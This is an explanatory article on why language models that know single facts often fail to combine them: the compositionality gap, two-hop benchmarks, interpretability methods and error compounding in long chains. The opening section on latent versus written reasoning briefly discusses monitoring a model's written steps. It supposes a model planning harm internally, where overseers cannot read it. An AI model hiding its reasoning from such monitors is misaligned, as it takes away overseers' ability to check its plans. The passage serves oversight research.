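# When language models know each fact but fail to combine them

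## What it means to know the parts and fail the whole

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a large amount of text. It learns many facts this way, but combining two of them is a separate ability. A model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, yet get "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected hundreds of cases like this for most of the models they studied, to find out where the process fails. The wrong answer is often the intermediate one, such as "Denmark" when the model is asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes this error as typical.

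The failure matters because people usually find out what a model knows by asking it. If a correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence that the model will use the fact elsewhere, much testing measures less than it seems to. Similarly, a developer who sees a model recite a safety rule can't assume the model will apply it.

An atomic fact is one that a single simple question can elicit, such as a person's birthplace. Biran and colleagues write each one as a triplet of source, relation and target, such as (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Looking up one such fact is a hop. In a two-hop question, the answer to the first lookup is the starting point of the second. For example, answering "Who was the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" means going from "Imagine" to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon, the middle term that the question doesn't name, the bridge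 entity.

A model can combine two facts in writing or internally. With written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, it writes the intermediate step before the answer: the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono. With latent reasoning, it has to answer "Yoko Ono" straight away and do any combining inside the network. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, care about this difference because it affects oversight. People can read and monitor the steps a model writes down. If models had to write to combine even two facts, they would probably have to write to plan anything complicated and harmful.

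A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined facts, because it may have taken a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that combines the facts would use her birth year, 1984, to reach the United States. But a model could also skip the year and answer "United States" because the phrase often appears in text with Johansson's name. Or it could ignore Johansson and guess "United States" because those words often follow "the country of". Biran and colleagues screened for such shortcuts by deleting parts of the question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they excluded the case if the model still produced "Yoko Ono" when given only "The spouse of the performer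 is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", because a correct answer would then not be evidence of two-hop reasoning.

### Counting the failure

Suppose a model gets each of two hops right 90% of the time, and success on one is independent of success on the other. It then gets both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions. Leaving lucky guesses aside, even a model that combined facts flawlessly would score only 81% on the two-hop questions, so errors on the individual hops are enough to explain a drop from 90% to 81%. By the same arithmetic, the score falls to 66% with four facts and 43% with eight.

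To isolate the combining step, one has to throw away every question where the model missed a part. What remains gives the compositionality gap:

compositionality gap = P(whole wrong | every part right)

Ofir Press and colleagues formalised this measure in 2023, and later work, including *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), credits them with it. The following example applies the measure to an imaginary model's results on 1,000 two-hop questions.

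| | Questions | Whole right | Whole wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 810 | 729 | 81 |
| At least one part wrong | 190 | 30 | 160 |

The model's accuracy on the joined questions is 75.9%, about 14 points below its score on single facts. Its compositionality gap is 81 out of 810, or 10%. The 30 right answers in the bottom row come from shortcuts or luck, and they raise the accuracy but don't affect the gap. Shortcuts can also produce right answers in the top row, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

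Some researchers report the complement, the fraction of joined questions that a model gets right when it has both parts right. For the imaginary model, this would be 90%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) uses this measure. Yang and colleagues call nearly the same quantity latent composability, but they also require that the model not write out the bridge entity, and they remove questions that a model could answer through shortcuts.

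Conditioning on the parts has its own weakness, because the table assumes that the model either has a fact or lacks it. Suppose instead that the model recalls each fact correctly nine times in ten. A tester asks for both parts, gets two right answers and keeps the question. To answer the joined question, the model must recall both facts again, which it does only 81% of the time. The tester records a gap of 19% even though the model combines facts without error.

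In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) criticize the standard measure because, they argue, one correct answer doesn't show stable access to a fact. They include a question only if the model gives each fact consistently across several paraphrases and also answers each sub-question correctly on its own. They call the remaining errors residual composition failure. They consider even that figure an upper bound, since an answer in a garbled format also counts as a failure.

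### Why the second lookup has to come later

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and each layer in turn adds an adjustment to it. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP. The MLPs seem to hold most of the stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers, the stack has 48 layers and the vocabulary has 50,257 entries.

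While the model computes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, which constrains how the model can answer two-hop questions. Biran and colleagues describe a route in which early layers encode John Lennon in the hidden state at the word "Imagine". Middle layers pass this information to the last word of the question, and later layers look up Lennon's spouse.

The facts may also be stored in the wrong order. Balesni and colleagues describe a case where the first fact is in the 20th block of layers and the second is in the 10th. By the time the model has identified the performer as Lennon, it has already passed the block where it could have looked up his spouse. It can still recall each fact separately, because a simple question needs only one lookup, which can happen in any block.

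Balesni and colleagues reason that if facts were scattered evenly across the layers, any two would be in the right order about half the time, and duplicate copies of a fact would improve the odds. Bad ordering alone could therefore make a model miss at most about half of its two-hop questions, so a model that misses nearly all of them must have another problem too.

Written reasoning removes the constraint. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the input, so every layer can process it, starting with the first.

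### Reading hidden states and swapping them

Two techniques let researchers check explanations like this one. The logit lens takes the step that normally converts the last layer's output into a ranking of possible next words and applies it to the hidden state at an earlier layer. When GPT-2 processed a research abstract containing the fragment "an aut", the lens gave "autoreceptor" at one layer and "autoregressive" at later ones. For a two-hop question, a researcher would look for Lennon's name in the middle layers.

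Failing to find it there is much less informative than finding it, because a hidden state can carry information that the final conversion doesn't decode. On one passage fed to GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, the plain lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, but a refined version with a trained translation for each layer produced interpretable output earlier.

The lens also can't show whether the model uses the information it holds. Researchers test this with patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with an example about two landmarks. They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal states. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen state with the corresponding saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that state carries information about which landmark the prompt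 names. Repeating the swap across layers and positions shows where that information matters.

The direction of a swap determines what it tests. Putting a state from a working run into a failing one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer, while the reverse swap tests whether the state it replaces is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a state can pass one test and fail the other. When an answer depends on two components together, repairing one of them in a failing run may change nothing, although damaging either one in a working run spoils the answer. Components that depend on each other in series can behave this way, and a two-hop question requires such a series. Some networks also have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one, which makes the disabled component look less important than it is. A swap also detects only what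 differs between the two prompts, so swapping states between a prompt about the Louvre and one about the Colosseum won't reveal the components that treat both as places.

Biran and colleagues adapted the method to the ordering problem. Their version, called back-patching, takes a hidden state from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer, in the same position of the same question, so that the model uses some of its layers twice. If a wrong answer then becomes right, the model had the information it needed, but in too late a layer to use it.

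### What "knows" can mean

All of this leans on the word "know", and people use it of language models in at least three ways.

A model is usually said to know a fact if it answers correctly when asked. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace this usage to tests in which a model fills in a blank such as "The capital of Germany is". This is a weak test because, as they point out, a model may answer Berlin there but Hamburg when the sentence is turned around, so stricter testers require the right answer under every paraphrase.

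A more demanding use of "know" requires the model to combine the fact with others. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. One definition, which they draw from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, requires the model to also believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. People don't strictly meet this definition either, since nobody believes every consequence of the axioms of arithmetic. A looser definition, which they take from J. L. Austin, requires the model to believe only the relevant consequences, and only with high probability. The compositionality gap measures knowing in roughly this looser sense.

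Finally, one can ask whether the model uses the fact when nobody has raised it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists use as one of its criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Philosophers have found that people, too, can know a fact and fail to use it. Most readers know the word "dreamt" but get stuck when asked for an English word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo, who give this example in *Fragmentation and Information Access*, conclude that a person can possess information for some purposes and lack it for others. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that models of the mind that divide beliefs into fragments handle such cases better than models with a single unified store. But fragmentation can't fully explain these failures. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) notes that people can often combine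 two or three relevant facts but fail with seven or eight, which the fragment models he knows of don't account for.

A model's knowledge is unintegrated when the model produces it on request but doesn't use it in another task that requires it. Two-hop questions, chains of dates and invented facts all test whether a model can combine facts. Edited facts do too, by showing whether a change to one fact carries over to its consequences. Rules that a model states and then breaks test whether its knowledge governs its conduct. These results are harder to interpret because a model can break a rule it knows for two reasons. The rule may have influenced the model but been outweighed by something else, or it may have had no influence, and only the second is a failure to connect.

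The worry that neural networks might learn pieces without being able to combine them is much older than language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, raised it against connectionism, the theory that minds are networks of simple units joined by weighted links. They argued that human thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The natural explanation is that both thoughts are made of the same reusable parts. A network without such parts could learn one thought without learning related ones, as one can learn single entries in a phrase book, so gaps in its abilities should "proliferate arbitrarily". It might infer P from "P and Q and R" but fail to infer P from "P and Q". Since human minds show no such gaps, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that minds are not networks of that kind.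 Connectionists answered with working models, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether these met the challenge. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, restates the challenge as a dilemma: a network that can't explain systematic thought is inadequate as a theory of mind, and one that explains it by building in a language of thought is no alternative to the language-of-thought theory. A language model that names Lennon and Ono but misses the question joining them looks much like the predicted gap. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also observed that people often do better at language tasks with pencil and paper, and took this to show that people lack memory or attention rather than the underlying competence. A model that fails when it must answer at once but succeeds when it can write out the steps could be interpreted the same way.

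## Two-hop questions about real people and places

The first measurements of the gap used questions about celebrities. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced Compositional Celebrities, a set of about 8,700 questions of 17 types, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (preprint 2022, published 2023). They tried to pair facts that were unlikely to appear together in a model's training text. Fourteen types ask for a fact about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its capital, currency or calling code. The other three ask about the year the celebrity was born, for example who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reuses the fourteen country types and counts 117 countries among the intermediate answers.

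Press and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training). *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) recounts that larger models improved faster on single facts than on two-hop questions, and the gap between knowing both facts and combining them did not shrink. Raw scores can make this hard to see. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 200 two-hop questions and answers 100 of them correctly, while a large model knows both facts for 400 and answers 200. The large model gets twice as many right, but each model fails half of the questions whose facts it knows. Press and colleagues' remedy was to have the model split a question into simpler ones in writing.

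In the same year, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, tested two smaller models, one answering from memory and the other from passages that contained the answers. When the models got both parts right, they still missed 15% and 12% of the joined questions. When they got only the second part right, they still answered 46% and 75% of the joined questions correctly. One model named the right stadium for the team that won the 2006 NFC championship, although it named the wrong team when asked who won. Some of these cases are unsurprising, because a question can have several intermediate answers and the model may not need all of them. But many of the right answers clearly didn't come from working through the two steps.

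Yang and colleagues investigated why size hadn't helped. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model family from Meta, on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the singer is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they replaced a different song's title with "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether this made Wonder's name more prominent in the hidden state. At the best layer, it did in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest. To test the second hop, they adjusted the hidden state to strengthen Wonder's name and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using the result, which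 Yang and colleagues suggest could be why the gap in GPT-3 didn't close. The evidence is indirect, since they intervened at one layer at a time and measured shifts in the model's predictions rather than whether its answers were correct.

Size does help on some other tasks. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) used four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and giving the opposite of a word in Spanish. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion, though all of the improvement came before 70 billion. Their prompts gave ten worked examples without stating the task, so models may have failed some questions because they didn't work out what to do. OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes out reasoning before it answers, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o answering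 directly.

### Screening out shortcuts

None of these early tests checked how often a question's first and last items appear together in training text, so shortcuts like the one from Scarlett Johansson to the United States could have inflated their scores.

Later in 2024, Yang and the four colleagues from the LLaMA-2 study took up this problem. They searched Dolma, an open collection of training text, for documents containing both the celebrity and the answer from each of Press and colleagues' questions. They found at least one for 85% of the questions. The figure was 100% for questions about capitals and 21% for questions asking for a country's name in Urdu. But the existence of such a document doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut. The figure was also 100% for questions about a country's latitude, because the answers were rounded to whole numbers, and a small number will turn up in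 some document about almost any celebrity.

SOCRATES is a question set designed to rule out shortcuts. It draws on facts from Wikidata, a public database, and favours pairs where the first and last items have little reason to appear together. It excludes questions where another route leads to the same answer. The Scarlett Johansson question fails this check because the United States is both her birth country and the host of the 1984 Olympics. SOCRATES also excludes questions with names that give away the middle step, such as the University of Washington. Two language models were asked to guess the country from the name alone, and a question was removed if either guessed correctly.

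Yang and colleagues then searched about 4.8 billion documents from six training collections and removed every question whose first and last items appeared in the same document, under any of their known names. This main filter left about 32,000 of the original 100,000 questions. They also reduced the number of questions about years, which outnumbered all the rest, and removed faulty questions, which left 7,232.

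The last check, made during testing, was to delete parts of the question, as Biran and colleagues had done. Turid Balke, a Norwegian actress, was born in 1921, the year for which Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Alibaba's open model Qwen 2 72B answered Einstein when asked who won the prize in the year Balke was born. It also answered Einstein when the prompt named no person and no year, so Yang and colleagues excluded the question for that model. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) applies the same kind of check to questions in several languages.

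Yang and colleagues also built a second set with nearly the same mix of question types but without this screening for shortcuts. On average, models scored about three times as high on this second set.

### Why countries were easy and years were hard

The researchers tested 41 models, instructing them to fill in a blank without explaining their answers. The two best models, both released in 2024 and long since superseded, correctly answered the following shares of the two-hop questions for which they had both parts right.

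| Hidden step | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including city and university | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mostly because the intermediate answer is a year in 96% of the questions. If it had been a country in three quarters of them, as in Compositional Celebrities, GPT-4o would have scored about 65% with the same abilities. An average over two-hop questions therefore means little unless the reader knows how often each type of intermediate answer appears.

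Leftover shortcuts seem to explain little of the models' success with country questions. The filter might have missed documents that linked the first and last items of these questions, making them easier than the others. Yang and colleagues tested this by also removing every country question whose two items appeared together in Google's search results. Scores fell by only 3% of their previous value on average, although just five models had enough questions left for the comparison.

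Unreliable recall of the single facts cannot explain the failure with years either. When GPT-4o could write out the steps, it had to recall both facts again, and it answered 92.8% of the joined questions correctly. Unreliable recall is therefore unlikely to account for more than the remaining 7%.

The models might also have failed because they didn't identify the birth year as the fact they needed. Yang and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step internally and use the person's year of birth without writing it down, but it scored 6.1%, no better than before. Writing out the intermediate answer helped. When Claude wrote out its steps and still failed, its written intermediate answer was wrong in 96% of cases.

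Yang and colleagues speculate that training text more often presents facts about countries in combination. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* offers some support from small models trained on invented people. These models could combine facts only about people whom the training text had already described in combined statements. The statements that helped, however, placed a person and the final answer side by side, which SOCRATES excludes. For the proposal to explain the SOCRATES results, a model would have to use examples about other people and universities to learn something more general, such as how to get from Cambodia to its national anthem in the middle of a sentence. Nobody has shown that this happened in the large models.

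Some evidence also suggests that models form the intermediate answer less often when it is a year. In Mistral 7B, an open model, Yang and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted it into a separate prompt designed to make the model put into words what the state represented. The model produced countries more often than years. This suggests that part of the failure occurs in the first lookup, whereas the LLaMA-2 results pointed to the second. But the method can miss information that is present in another form, and the result doesn't explain why years are harder to recover.

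The country and year questions also differ in more than the hidden step. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem, and most of the others ask for a numeric country code. The year questions ask who won a prize, who led the host country of a summit or where an event took place. No question type keeps the second fact the same while changing the hidden step from a country to a year. The 80% and 5% figures therefore compare questions that differ in both the hidden step and the second fact, which is too little evidence to conclude that models can join facts through countries but not through years. Anthems may just be easy to retrieve once the model has the country.

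### Joining facts across languages

In the tests so far, most models had to recall the facts as well as join them. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, removed the need for recall by giving models two documents, one for each hop, sometimes in different languages. For example, one question asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film. The models had to find in an English document that the actress was Shirley Temple, and in a French one that Temple served as chief of protocol. Meng and colleagues first discarded questions that the models could answer with either document missing, which served the same purpose as the filters in SOCRATES.

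They also gave the two sub-questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and found that it sometimes answered both correctly but missed the joined question. These cases made up the largest share of its wrong answers, 18%, when the question and both documents were in Chinese. The share was 14% when everything was in English, and averaged between 5% and 11% when at least one document was in a different language from the question. Mixing languages made the model less accurate overall, but didn't make this kind of failure a larger share of its errors. Because these percentages are shares of errors and not of all questions, they can't be compared directly with the compositionality gap.

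The reverse mismatch was more common. When languages were mixed and the question was in Chinese, 33% of the model's correct answers came with a wrong answer to the first sub-question. Meng and colleagues didn't treat these as mere shortcuts, because the first document still contributed to the answer. Deleting its words lowered the probability of the right answer, and adding documents on similar topics hurt performance. A model can apparently use information to answer one question but fail to state it when asked another. If so, the usual practice of keeping only questions where both parts are right will discard some cases where the model did combine the facts.

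Meng and colleagues then tried to correct the cases where the model could answer both sub-questions but not the original question. Telling it to think step by step helped only partly. It did better when they gave it the first sub-question, put the answer into the second, and then presented both questions and answers before asking the original question again. The average score on these cases rose from 7.16% to 39.77%, measured by word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. People had written the sub-questions in advance, so the result shows how much a good breakdown of the question can help, but not whether a model can produce one.

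Even 39.77% is surprisingly low, because the second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question, so the model only had to repeat it at the final stage. Supplying the correct answers to both sub-questions made little further difference. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to the form of the final answer, since the model's errors on the full set included incomplete answers and answers in the wrong language. If so, the original 18% also partly reflects how the model worded its answers.

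### What a test with real facts can establish

A tester who uses real facts rarely knows what text a model was trained on. The companies behind GPT-4o and Claude don't publish their training text, so SOCRATES uses 4.8 billion documents as a stand-in. The developers of OLMo 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, did release its training text, in order, along with 557 snapshots of the model taken during training. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions where OLMo learned both single facts at some point, the first and last items never appeared together in its training text, and the model didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of the joined questions correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. The 557 snapshots gave many chances for a lucky answer, but this order is what we would expect if the model was combining facts. It suggests that ordinary training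 can produce the ability, at least occasionally, in a fairly small model.

For most models, it is less certain that a right answer came from combining two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions where it answered both the separate steps and the combined question correctly. When it translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the logit lens showed the English opposite in the middle layers, before the Spanish word. When it went from a film to its director's birth year, the lens showed no sign of the director. The model may have stored a direct link between the film and the year, or the director's name may have been present in a form the lens couldn't read.

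Failures are easier to interpret if the tester also lets the model write out its reasoning. When GPT-4o states both facts and reaches the right answer in writing, but gets it wrong when it has to answer immediately, it must know the facts and understand the question. It lacks a way to combine those two facts internally for that wording of the question. It may still be able to combine another pair of facts, as the country questions show.

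## Long chains of known facts, with and without written steps

GPT-4o could answer most two-hop questions when it could write out the steps. Questions that need more facts are harder because each fact adds a chance of error. Yu and colleagues, whose stricter check of what a model knows was described earlier, tested models on questions that need up to 11 facts and let them write a few sentences before answering.

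Yu and colleagues' benchmark has 390 questions about 79 historical facts, such as the invention of the telephone in 1876. The simplest questions ask which of two events came first, and the two are always more than 50 years apart. Others ask a model to rank several events by date, pick out what happened after a given event, or find what happened between two others. Yu and colleagues call the number of facts in a question its depth. No date depends on another, so the model can recall the dates in any order and then compare them. This means there is no bridge entity, and the facts aren't hops in the usual sense.

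A question counts only if the model passes that check on both the individual facts and the sub-questions. Models without instruction training recalled fewer than 15% of the facts reliably, so almost none of their questions qualified. For the other models, checking the sub-questions alone would have raised the overall failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unstable recall therefore explains part of the gap, but most of the failures remain.

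### Similar knowledge, different results

Three of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and Nous Research's DeepHermes-3, reliably recalled between 88% and 90% of the facts. On the two-event questions, Qwen3 missed none of 17, Qwen2.5 missed 3 of 25 (12%) and DeepHermes missed 9 of 19 (47%), about as bad as guessing. Yu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from training. Qwen3 was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, whereas DeepHermes was trained to imitate written reasoning. But the models differ in other ways too, and the samples are tiny. On a separate set of 360 short questions, Qwen3 missed none, Qwen2.5 missed 11% and DeepHermes missed 16%. The order is the same, but the gap between best and worst is only a third as large.

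Both models failed more often when questions involved more facts. Qwen2.5 missed 70% of questions at depth 4 and 81% at depth 8, while Qwen3's failure rate rose from 57% to over 90%. Failure also depended on the type of question. At depth 4, Qwen3 missed 93% of the rankings but only 39% of the questions about what came after an event. Four events can be ordered in 24 ways, and one misplaced event makes the whole ranking wrong.

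These rates are rough because many of the percentages come from fewer than 40 questions, and the depth-8 figure for Qwen3 comes from about a dozen. The researchers also pooled seven-fact questions with four-fact ones, and similarly combined questions of different lengths at greater depths. All the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

Grading is a bigger problem, because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers. When one of the researchers marked 225 of them by hand, Gemini had rejected 43% of the answers the researcher considered correct, and 76% of those from Qwen2.5. The sample deliberately included many disputed answers, so Gemini was probably more accurate overall, but the published failure rates are likely to be too high, and by different amounts for different models. Some answer keys are also wrong. In one published example of failure, from a smaller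 side test, the question was what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model correctly answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, but the key has the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Training on some lengths and testing on others

To isolate the effect of training, Yu and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning. Each copy wrote eight answers to each question and received a reward for the correct ones. The copies differed in which depths they practised on and, in two cases, in how much training they received. The table gives the percentage of qualifying questions each copy missed.

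| Depths in training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| 2, 4 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 52.4 | 76.9 |
| 2, 4, 6 (more training) | 0.0 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 71.9 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 (more training) | 0.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 36.0 |

Factual recall barely changed, so the copies had become better at using facts they already had. But the improvement shrank quickly at depths beyond those in their training. Training on depths 2 and 4 cut the failure rate by 45 points at depth 4, 19 points at depth 6 and only 7 points at depth 8. Even the copy with more training on depths up to 6 failed 72% of the time at depth 8.

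The copies may have been tested on the same questions they were trained on, which could inflate the large gains at practised depths. The training sets contain 120, 210 and 300 questions, the same numbers the benchmark has at those depths, and the researchers don't describe a separate test set. Memorised answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because another copy, trained to reproduce the correct answers at depths 2 and 4, still missed 64% at depth 4. A copy trained to imitate worked reasoning missed 77%, slightly more than the model missed without training. The figures for unpractised depths are more reliable, and they show little transfer.

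### What longer reasoning repaired

The prompts in all of these tests asked for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer, so the failures aren't limited to latent reasoning. When Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 for only the answer, its accuracy on 122 qualifying questions fell from 26% to 20%, and it declined to answer a quarter of them.

Four sentences leave little room to list and sort eight dates. When Qwen3 could write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, its failure rate fell from 57% to 29% at depth 4 and from 92% to 23% at depth 8. The reported reduction is three- to fivefold, but these figures show a twofold drop at depth 4 and a fourfold drop at depth 8. When told to work step by step, Qwen2.5 cut its failure rate by less than a factor of two at every depth and did not improve on two-event questions. Both models also recalled fewer facts reliably, so the set of qualifying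 questions changed somewhat. Qwen3 corrected 23 of its 32 earlier failures, which is a more direct comparison.

Longer reasoning cut failures on ranking questions to 4%. This makes sense if the model had failed mainly because it had to sort dates it hadn't written down. Sorting itself is easy for newer models. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), almost every model sorted lists of numbers perfectly.

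Errors were more persistent on questions about what came after an event, and Qwen3 still missed 53% of them. Faulty questions could account for some of these errors. The published example asks which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215, and two of them did (the Black Death and the invention of the printing press). A model that names only one could be marked wrong, depending on the answer key.

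### When the facts are in the prompt

If a model fails when its prompt contains all the facts it needs, poor recall from training can't be the reason. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 this way on 165 questions about fictional families, places and quantities. They report that the model answered every sub-question correctly in 36 cases, but got the question that combined them wrong in 32 of those (88.9%).

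That figure is wrong. The rows of the table add up to 28 failures, or 78%, but that can't be right either. The model correctly answered 97% of the 33 questions about which places lie further east, so it made one mistake, yet the table lists 11 failures among the 12 of these questions that qualified. The row for northward questions has the same problem, with two mistakes overall but five failures. If the accuracy figures are correct and the other rows stand, there were at most 15 failures, or 42%. The numbers are too inconsistent to support the paper's conclusion from this test that the bottleneck is assembling facts rather than finding them.

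A study of chemistry questions gives better evidence. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on questions with one to four hops, after removing questions that models could answer from memory. In one condition, they gave the model all the paragraphs used to write the question and nothing else, which was only about 750 tokens even for four hops. In the other, the model had to search for evidence in stages, revising its hypothesis and deciding when to stop.

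The models did better when they had to search, by up to 25.6 percentage points, even though they could miss evidence that the first condition guaranteed. Models without special training in reasoning gained the most. Searching in stages makes a model settle one step before it moves to the next, much as written reasoning does. It also gives the model more computation and possibly more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of taking the steps in order. Astaraki and colleagues also found that models in the staged runs often failed to combine the evidence even when they had retrieved everything they needed.

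Irrelevant but plausible text makes the task harder. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), each question comes with decoy paragraphs that lead to false chains. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 52.8 on two-hop questions to 36.1 on four-hop questions. Questions with more hops also had more decoys, so chain length explains only part of the drop.

### How small errors multiply

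Long chains can fail even when a model is good at every step. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued this about the models of the time in *Faith and Fate*, using multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. They drew each problem as a computation graph, in which each intermediate result is a point with arrows leading to it from the results it depends on. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, one works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes the 3, carries the 6, and adds it to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, which makes 343. The depth of the problem is the length of the longest path through the graph.

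The graph shows where an answer went wrong. A model may get a step wrong, or it may do the step correctly on a wrong number from an earlier step. Dziri and colleagues found that the second kind of error was usually more common. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed at larger ones, much as the copies of Qwen2.5 did with longer questions. They concluded that the models were matching familiar pieces of calculations and had not learned the general procedure.

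The arithmetic of compounding errors applies to any model. If each step is 99% reliable, errors are independent and nothing gets corrected, the chance of finishing without a mistake is:

- over 10 steps, 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%
- over 100 steps, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises an encouraging result of the same calculation. A model that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that is 99.9% reliable has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show up on a test of single facts, makes the chain ten times as long.

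Checking changes the calculation more fundamentally. Suppose a model reviews each step before moving on and catches nine errors out of ten. Its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Backtracking can help even after an error has got through. Dziri and colleagues included a chance *c* of recovering from an earlier mistake at each step. If *e* is the chance of making a new one, the success rate on a very long chain levels off at:

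*c* / (*c* + *e*)

They assumed that *c*, the chance of repairing a mistake at each step, was close to zero, since a model that never rechecks its work can recover only by luck. If a model has a 10% chance of repairing a mistake at each step and a 1% chance of making one, its success rate levels off at about 91% as the chain grows. To repair mistakes, though, the model has to recognise them, and a check that repeats the same faulty reasoning will miss them.

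Real models don't make errors at a constant rate either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total, so the models had been given every fact and the procedure. Most got the first step right nearly every time, but when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best in this first test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. One reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, models became less accurate on later turns, even though they were scored on whether they updated the previous total correctly. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh.

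### Where frontier models now succeed

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list whose numbers each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the large models tested could handle more than about six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5, released in 2025, handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. So the best reasoning models in 2025 could already carry out long chains of simple, clearly specified steps. Addition is a relatively easy case, however, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups.

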